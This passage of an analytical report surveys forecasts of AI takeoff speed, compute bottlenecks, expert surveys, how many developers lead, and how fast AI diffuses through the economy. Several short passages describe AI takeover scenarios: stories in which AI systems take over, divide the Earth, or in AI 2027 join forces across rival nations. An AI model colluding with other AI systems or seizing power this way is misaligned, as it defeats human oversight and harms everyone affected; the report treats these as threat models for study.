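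Tadepalli calculates one return for capability and another for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. His central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the runs produced an explosion, which suggests that present data cannot settle the question. Much of the uncertainty comes from the speed of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

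Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the company's model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. They add that the gain per point seems to be rising.

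Even this cautious result depends on the estimate of efficiency progress. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that each year developers need a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of a tenth as much. With that estimate and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the reported gain of 9 per cent would exceed it instead of falling short. The two estimates cover different parts of the training process, so the newer one cannot simply replace the older.

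### When research needs chips as well as researchers

The simple equation leaves out experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which uses chips. If developers cannot get more chips, additional AI researchers will eventually have to wait for one another's experiments to finish, so each will contribute less.

Setting a to 1 and b to 0.8 gives the top row of the table of doublings. Now suppose that research effort depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, so that it equals the square root of their product. If the number of chips is fixed, a hundred times as much AI labour produces only ten times as much research effort. The effective value of a falls from 1 to 0.5 while b stays at 0.8, so a−b falls from 0.2 to −0.3. Changing this one assumption moves the forecast from the top row to the bottom one, and five doublings take 47 months instead of 23.

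The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. In the square-root example, it is 1. If it is above 1, a developer with enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits progress, however much labour the developer has.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the authors could look at how far companies shifted from one to the other. They analysed the data in two ways:

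- They first treated all computing power for research as the same. The elasticity came out at 2.58, so labour could easily replace chips.
- They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more chips. The elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour could not replace chips at all.

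The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether a software-only explosion is possible, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. More efficient software does not automatically remove this need, because it reduces the compute required for experiments and final training runs in the same proportion. Better methods of predicting large-scale results from small experiments could remove it. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make such predictions from very small scales, and conclude that the existing evidence is mixed.

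The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took up about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect the first elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

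Whitfill also co-wrote the estimates of a and b that Chan and colleagues use. The takeoff literature therefore contains fewer independent measurements than the number of papers suggests.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with a more detailed one that has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an "Automated Coder", defined as AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI takes over "research taste", meaning judgements such as which experiments are worth running. The third covers the growth in capability from there to superintelligence.

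For the first stage, the team's preferred method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

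The result depends heavily on the starting value. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting there, the excess over 1 would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months. If uplift instead starts at 2 and the excess doubles every 3.5 months, as the team calculates from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the growth takes only 15 months.

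The table lists the model's main quantities, as the AI Futures Project gives them in its update for the second quarter of 2026.

| Quantity | Stage | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI capability | All | 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Measured on benchmarks |
| Present coding uplift | Coding | 2 | Judged, from staff surveys, METR's study and a colleague's estimate |
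| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Coding | 5 months | Judged, from staff surveys and colleagues' opinions |
| Uplift at Automated Coder | Coding | 20 in the simple version, 32 in the full model | Judged in the simple version, calculated in the full model |
| How much more a top researcher's judgement is worth than a median researcher's | Research judgement | About 4 | Judged |
| How steeply AI's research judgement improves | Research judgement | 2.3 to 3, depending on the author | Judged, partly from an unpublished test |
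| Training needed before better software takes effect | Later growth | Simulated | Calculated from assumptions about the leading company's training run |

Measured trends matter most for the period before AI has automated coding. After that, the speed of takeoff depends more on how good AI becomes at research judgement, and for this the team relies mostly on its own estimates. The coding values in the table are Kokotajlo's, and his co-authors chose different ones.

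The team also estimated the arrival of the Automated Coder from METR's measurements of task length and from the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo says this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the parameters for every method. They tried to choose them without looking at the results, but Eli Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own values for uplift.

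Earlier versions of the model assumed that better software takes effect at once, as the growth equation does. The new version simulates the leading company's training runs, because a developer has to train a model before benefiting from most improvements. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, and it resembles Ord's point about generation time.

The authors then adjust the model's results by hand, so the published forecasts are based partly on the model and partly on their opinions. Lifland speeds up the model's takeoff, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures better chips. In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead, the third author, sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts, to allow for steps that must happen in sequence. He also sets maximum lengths in many simulations.

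They also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Before this update the team had not been clear about that assumption, and some members had been forecasting different things. The team has revised its dates several times, but those revisions are mostly about when takeoff begins, and less about how fast it would be.

### Experiments, data and hardware as limits

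Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to illustrate how slowly feedback from the real world arrives. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and losing a game does no harm. Better software lets self-driving cars drive in more situations and collect more data, which improves the software further, but this process has taken over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Drug trials and tests of economic policy are slow for similar reasons.

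The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more examples than a person does, and nothing prevents future AI from learning as efficiently as people or more so. This is a strong reply to any claim that the present speed is a natural limit, but it is weaker where the experiment itself takes time. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, however quickly the researchers learn from it.

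The disagreement then depends on whether AI research gives quick feedback, like chess, or slow feedback, like medicine. Much of the research happens on computers, and a researcher can quickly measure whether a change makes a program faster. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason to expect developers to automate AI research before most other work. But researchers have no such quick test when a change requires a long training run, and a small experiment may be a poor guide to what works in a very large model.

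Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research means more progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. They point to a study of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research could become conformist, but says the field has been progressing very fast by every available measure. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a is low, and millions of AI researchers trained on the same papers might explore the same few ideas.

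Part of the argument is only about words. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment at which AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project says its model contains no such moment either, and the fastest case in the table of doublings is smooth for almost four years. Both sides can expect gradual change and still disagree about how steep it will be.

Data could be another limit, and Chan and colleagues think the expected shortage of internet text could slow progress after 2028. People may also be unable to produce useful examples for AI that outperforms them. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. That works where a computer can check the answer, but biology and most other fields need slower and more expensive tests.

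Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI would improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, writing code and proving theorems, while its other abilities grew more slowly. In that case, the loop inside the laboratory would work as *AI 2027* describes, but many of its products would still need the outside feedback that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. A narrow system might also discover more general learning methods, which would then lead to the broad acceleration.

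The acceleration could also stop early. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the other would still need as much as before, so total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. An observer could easily mistake its early part for the beginning of an explosion.

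Hardware may also limit software progress because some of the most valuable software improvements, including the transformer, help large training runs much more than small ones. If this is true of improvements in general, better software would be worth less once developers stopped adding chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other methods, though nobody knows how many there are to find.

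These limits apply to a takeoff driven by software alone. AI that improved chip design or automated chip factories would bring chip production into the feedback loop, though this would happen more slowly at first. Barriers to adoption are separate from these limits, because a company can use its newest AI in its own research before anyone else has access to it.

### What forecasters expect

In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions). METR stresses that the sample is small and that the eight experts are not representative of AI researchers.

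The main question was about effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. Doubling computing power while halving the amount the software needs for the same job increases effective compute fourfold. METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. The median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

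METR then asked what participants would think if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly moved, reaching 20.5 per cent. The gap between the groups shrank from twelve points to two and a half, as would be expected if they differed mainly in the evidence they expected to see. Even under that assumption about AI, the median expert put the odds at about four to one against a threefold acceleration by 2029. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, on a different measure.

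High scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have done little to change the forecasts of experts or superforecasters, because many participants already expected AI to reach those scores by 2027. If a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would have thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

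The groups were much further apart on what acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 per cent and the experts' was above 18 per cent. The gap remained when METR asked them to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Their written explanations suggest that this was partly because the experts generally assumed a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this and doubted that AGI would have such effects anyway. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what the hypothetical acceleration meant, although METR had worked hard to define it.

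The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel's fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The institute designed this wave to explore whether AI would accelerate its own development, but the results it highlights are about possible signs of acceleration rather than acceleration itself.

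The median expert in the survey expected the best AI to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The experts clearly failed to anticipate this progress, though a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Forecasts also varied widely within the panel, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60 per cent by 2030.

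The panel's economic forecasts imply growth without a sudden break. The median expert expected the value per employee of leading AI companies to rise from $14.2 million in 2025 to $20 million in 2030. The median expert also expected at least three companies with five or fewer employees to be worth $10 billion each by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster put the date at 2033. Experts expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, and superforecasters expected 86.

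Panellists gave similar numbers for different reasons. Some saw the high valuations and rapid construction of data centres as a bubble. Others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring more people.

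## Actor count: one leading project, two rival states or many developers

The number of actors in an AI scenario depends on what its authors count. In late 2026, people describing the same world could count three American companies near the top of the public rankings, two states competing over AI, or thousands of organisations running capable models on their own computers.

Some authors also count AI systems that pursue their own goals as actors. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* treats "AI-enabled machines" as a new set of actors that states will have to work with. The number of actors can then change within a single scenario, as it does when the American and Chinese AI systems join forces in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*.

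The number of owners can also differ from the number of developers. If a government nationalised five laboratories and ran them as separate teams, there would still be five developers but only one owner. *Pivots and Pathways*, which classifies futures by how centralised ownership is, would record a large change, but the number of research teams would not change.

Which developers count as "close enough to the front" also depends on the risk. If the worry is that one country will dominate the others, the gap between first and second place matters most. If the worry is that someone will use AI for a cyberattack, every group with a capable enough model counts, however far ahead the leader is. An expert who expects a single dominant project and one who expects many dangerous actors may therefore both be right.

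### Why the field might narrow or stay crowded

People who expect few actors often start with cost. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, and few other companies could keep up.

Matching the leader takes less computing power the longer a company waits. On Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate of efficiency progress, a company that gets there a year late needs a third as much as the leader used, but one that gets there four months late still needs about 70 per cent. Better efficiency alone therefore doesn't explain how a much poorer company could stay only a few months behind.

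Copying might help trailing developers keep up with the leader. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, or work out from a rival's product which ideas are worth trying. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how some people expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and costlier. A company that only copies can get close to the leader but never pass it.

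A leader can make copying harder by publishing less and keeping its best models to itself, but it cannot easily stop its researchers from changing jobs. In CFG's *Plateau* scenario, rivals hire people away from the leading company after its breakthrough and learn how it was done. Four months later, one rival has a comparable model. New employees bring ideas but not chips, so hiring them helps a rival most when it already has enough computing power.

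Open-weight models spread AI even further, but they add many more users than developers, because training a better successor still takes a great deal of computing power. New open models could also become scarce. In CFG's *Big AI*, a series of deepfake crises pushes the United States towards restricting open models, and investors demand closed ones. After the attacks in "decentralised mayhem", small companies have to buy protection from the large closed providers, so the open release strengthens the companies it was supposed to compete with.

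A government might also merge its country's leading projects. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the government set up a separate body to track rival countries' progress, because the people building AGI would have an incentive to exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Under its proposal, this body would also plan for China achieving AGI, theft of model weights, military threats and "internal power grabs". Even a fully centralised project would therefore face rivals abroad and perhaps factions inside. If the rival government merged its own companies in response, there would be far fewer companies, but two states would still be competing.

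The remaining argument for few actors is that a lead could grow by itself once AI does the research, because the developer with the best AI would also have the best researchers. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argued in an August report that the first state to build AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, and might fail. This is a good reason to doubt that the leader would dominate the world, but it doesn't show that anyone would catch up with the leader's technology.

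### How takeoff speed changes the value of a lead

Whether a lead grows depends heavily on takeoff speed. If a follower goes through the same development as the leader L months later, and capability doubles every T months, the leader's capability is 2^(L/T) times the follower's. The table applies this formula to leads of three and nine months, the two ends of the range for the fictional OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027*.

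| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times |

Two experts can agree on how many months separate the leading developers and still disagree about how many of those developers matter, because they expect different takeoff speeds. A company three months behind is a serious competitor if AI capabilities double every six months, but it may be irrelevant if they double every month.

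Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of task length to estimate that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the delay stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks 21 times as long.

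But the delay might shrink in a faster takeoff. If AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up invention, the ratio will hardly change. If rivals need four months because people take that long to change jobs, negotiate contracts and build data centres, the delay will stay the same and a faster takeoff will leave them further behind. The delay will probably shrink, but by a smaller proportion than the takeoff, because AI can speed up research on a computer more easily than construction or hiring. A fast takeoff would then favour fewer actors, though less strongly than the table suggests.

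AI safety researchers were already separating speed from number in 2021, when a comparison of seven stories about AI takeover treated them as different variables. It called a takeover fast if AI capabilities suddenly jumped far above their past trend. It counted the AI systems that took over, and not the companies that built them. There were stories for all four combinations:

| | One AI system takes over | Many AI systems take over |
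|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump** | The "brain in a box" familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Andrew Critch's "Flash economy" |
| **Gradual progress** | Daniel Kokotajlo's "Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage" | Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" |

In "Flash economy", several systems become superintelligent over a few months, just slowly enough for the necessary advances to spread between them. They then divide the Earth and nearby space among themselves. In Kokotajlo's story, progress is gradual, but one AI buys more computing hardware than the others, puts more effort into improving itself and slowly pulls ahead. Takeoff speed therefore affects how many leading actors are likely, but it doesn't determine the number.

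Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers around that time, asking them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, respondents gave a 16 per cent chance that it had happened roughly as in the "brain in a box" story, the best-known scenario, in which a single machine suddenly becomes superintelligent. They gave about twice that probability to two versions of "What failure looks like" combined.

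### Theft, chip shortages and waiting

The lead-time formula fails when the follower does not simply repeat the leader's progress later, and theft is the clearest case. In *AI 2027*, a theft removes most of OpenBrain's lead in a single day. A fast takeoff makes theft more valuable because the thief skips more doublings, but the stolen model also goes out of date sooner. The victim still has its chips and researchers, so the gap will open again unless the thief has comparable resources.

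A shortage of chips can make a lead grow even in a slow takeoff. Suppose two companies start with equal capability, but the one with more chips doubles its capability every six months and the other doubles every year. After three years, the first company is eight times ahead, although neither has had anything like an intelligence explosion. If the leader also runs short of chips for experiments, its progress slows and its rivals have time to catch up.

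Anthropic bases its two scenarios for 2028 on competition between the United States and China. In one, the United States fails to close loopholes in its chip controls, and Chinese companies catch up with or overtake American ones. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and would gain from tighter controls, so its scenarios are best read partly as advocacy.

A leader can also choose to wait. If it is three months ahead and stops development for three months to check that its AI is safe, it will lose its lead unless its rivals stop too. If it keeps developing AI but delays the release, it keeps its real lead and falls only in the public rankings.

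### What different counts imply for coordination

Agreements to slow down get harder to keep as the number of developers rises. Suppose each developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is about 90 per cent with two developers and 60 per cent with ten. In reality, a developer that suspects another of cheating is more likely to cheat too, so their choices are not independent.

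*AI 2027* has only two states that matter, and they still fail to coordinate in time, because the Chinese project is so close behind that stopping looks dangerous to the Americans. A RAND model of the race to AGI also suggests that incentives will favour speed until the competitors have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

CFG varies the number of actors and finds problems with both few and many. In *Diplomacy*, coordination reduces the number of actors because only a few companies get licences. In *Plateau*, which has many developers, governments act only after the damage is done. The United States, the European Union and China all ban the open publication of very large models, but the next international AI summit still attracts mostly Western countries.

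*Pivots and Pathways* does not forecast any of its futures, so it gives no reason to expect coordination to succeed or fail. Another RAND study, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), explores more of the consequences through eight scenarios. In "The New '90s", centralised development keeps the United States ahead, while in "Cold War 2", decentralised development helps its rivals. In "The Corked Bottle", a malfunction frightens several actors into stopping AGI development. The actors in *AI 2027* do not stop, even though there are few of them.

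Having fewer actors would not necessarily be safer. A Canadian workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, lists a single unconstrained actor as a danger, alongside rivalry between superpowers and a superintelligence that escapes control. If several companies stay in the market, competition law may discourage them from working together on safety. In a May report, CNAS (2026) asks American policymakers to define how much concentration is acceptable and when AI companies may share information for safety purposes.

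### The gaps between developers in late 2026

No company had a large public lead in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google about two points behind OpenAI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October.

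Which project leads also depends on the subject tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but puts Anthropic's model three points ahead in software engineering. At the AI Futures Project's rate of 15 points a year, a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Ordinary revisions to the scores can also be that large, since Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a newer test of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but calls it bad at software engineering.

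The three companies are therefore closer together than OpenBrain and its competitors in *AI 2027*, and no company has the one-year lead of CFG's clear front-runner. These rankings cover only public models, so a company with a much stronger private model could have a lead that outsiders can't measure.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from two months to seven. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate made just after a release will show a smaller gap than one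 made just before.

The measured lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a much longer lag in cybersecurity, where a few months might decide whether defenders have time to prepare. Developers' own claims are more optimistic. Moonshot described its earlier Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), but by Raschka's method it was 95 days behind at release.

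It is also hard to tell whether the gap is closing. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one index and found that open models would catch up on 3 December, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin did not take the result seriously, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Mozilla's figures show the task length of open models doubling every 3.9 months, which would let them catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. This projection also calls for caution, because Mozilla supports open AI and the earlier extrapolation failed.

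The gap hardly matters for many purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The number of actors therefore depends on whether one counts the many organisations able to use strong AI or only the handful able to build the next leading model.

These measurements weaken the assumption that one project has a comfortable lead, which Eli Lifland had already come to doubt. But someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept every figure here and still predict that one project will leave the others behind. If capability doubled every month, a seven-week lead would make the leading project about three times as capable as its nearest rival.

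### What the November chip rule may change

Chinese developers have been using advanced American chips in foreign data centres without having to import them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told the Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

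Slower releases would increase the average delay even if each new model were as competitive as before. Suppose a company releases a model that is three months behind and replaces it six months later. Its delay grows from three months to nine, and averages six. With a year between releases, it grows to fifteen months and averages nine. Other Chinese companies might release something better in the meantime, but slower releases would increase their average delay too. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the possible gap, and lists an American crackdown on distillation as another cause.

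The rule would have less effect on what people can download. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models in early December. If Chinese companies stopped releasing competitive models and American ones kept their present pace, the delay for open models would rise from about three months to about six. The rule could also lengthen the United States' lead over China without giving Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or any other American company a clear lead over the rest.

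## Deployment pace: disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy

AI changes an economy only when people and organisations use it, so two experts who expect the same technology in the same year can still predict very different economic effects. Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In a country that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, the lowest estimate would make the economy 1 per cent larger after ten years than it would be without AI, while the highest would make it about 13 times as large.

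The forecasters may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how equally capable AI would affect the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change is about the effects. They think AI would take decades to transform the economy even if its capabilities kept improving rapidly.

### Four stages between a new model and a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt a standard theory of how innovations spread. They divide the process into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation, and expect each stage to take time for its own reasons.

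Slow feedback from the real world limits the invention of new methods and models, such as large language models. Developers also lack some of the knowledge they need. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that companies keep much of it secret and employees never write down a lot of the rest. Test results can make a model look more useful than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards remembering the law, which is only part of a lawyer's job.

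Innovation turns a model into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. The main obstacle is reliability. Narayanan says in an interview with O'Reilly that people expect software to behave the same way every time, which language models don't do. Small error rates also compound. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete a twenty-step task only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

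During early adoption, people learn what a product is good for, where it fails and how to work around the failures. They have to be especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

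Adaptation is the reorganisation of companies, industries, laws and habits around the technology. Narayanan expects it to take longest, because individuals and companies often cannot make these changes alone. For example, air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay.

If the four stages took two, two, five and fifteen years, AI that made invention instantaneous would shorten the whole process only from 24 years to 22. This hypothetical example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than others about the speed of research. In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough.

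They add that AI often speeds up work that was not causing the delay. Earlier technologies have already made many office tasks faster, and regulation often causes the delays that remain. In fields such as law, competition can also cancel out the gains. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a case write twice as many documents, the court will have more to read and the case may not end any sooner.

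### Could very capable AI remove the barriers?

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong users, because the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. The two had compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the systems relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project replies that these examples belong to the 2010s, when a hospital that wanted AI had to approve, buy and install a specialised system. A doctor can now open a chatbot and type in a question. Because AI is so general and responds to ordinary language, people can use it much as they would an assistant, sometimes against their employer's rules.

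The team also argues that only AI companies, the government and the armed forces need to adopt AI quickly for its scenario to come true. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own products. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The team accepts that factories would change more slowly, but expects AI to help there too. Second Thoughts adds that a few bold companies or lightly regulated countries might adopt AI first and outcompete the rest, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws.

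Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important limits are outside the AI system, so a better system will not remove them. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but have far more power because of their tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than well-equipped people at tasks where chance limits everyone, such as predicting elections. If they are right, even a very intelligent planner may find no way around a bureaucracy. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, sees no reason to think that evolution brought people close to the best possible performance at such tasks. Even AI that was no better than people might matter a great deal if millions of copies worked at high speed.

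The AI Futures Project's reply works better for some barriers than for others. AI that makes fewer mistakes removes much of the reliability problem, and AI that can explain itself shortens the time people need to learn to use it. But if the law requires a doctor's signature, legislators have to change the law, whatever the AI can do. They might do so quickly if other countries were getting rich from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this. They say that many limits should remain outside the system and that their essay is as much a prescription as a prediction. If a government abolished the limits, their forecast would be wrong, but that wouldn't show that their account of the barriers was mistaken.

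The two sides also disagree about how much the wider economy matters. In *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen inside one company, so national output could look ordinary until shortly before superintelligence arrives.

### Adoption, jobs and productivity up to early 2026

Both sides cite doctors' use of AI as evidence. The AI Futures Project mentions a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

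Narayanan and Kapoor use "deployment" to mean a company making a capability available, and "diffusion" to mean people using it enough to change how they work. Deployment pace, as defined at the start, includes both. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In August 2025, OpenAI began switching users to these models automatically, and use rose dramatically, so one product change removed much of a real barrier to diffusion.

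The number of users is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. This raised output per hour by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that an hour with AI was about 25 per cent more productive than one without it.

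The evidence on jobs was still mixed in early 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, review several studies:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Wages in those occupations had risen.
- Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not clearly linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.
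- Davis found in 2026 that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.
- Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed.

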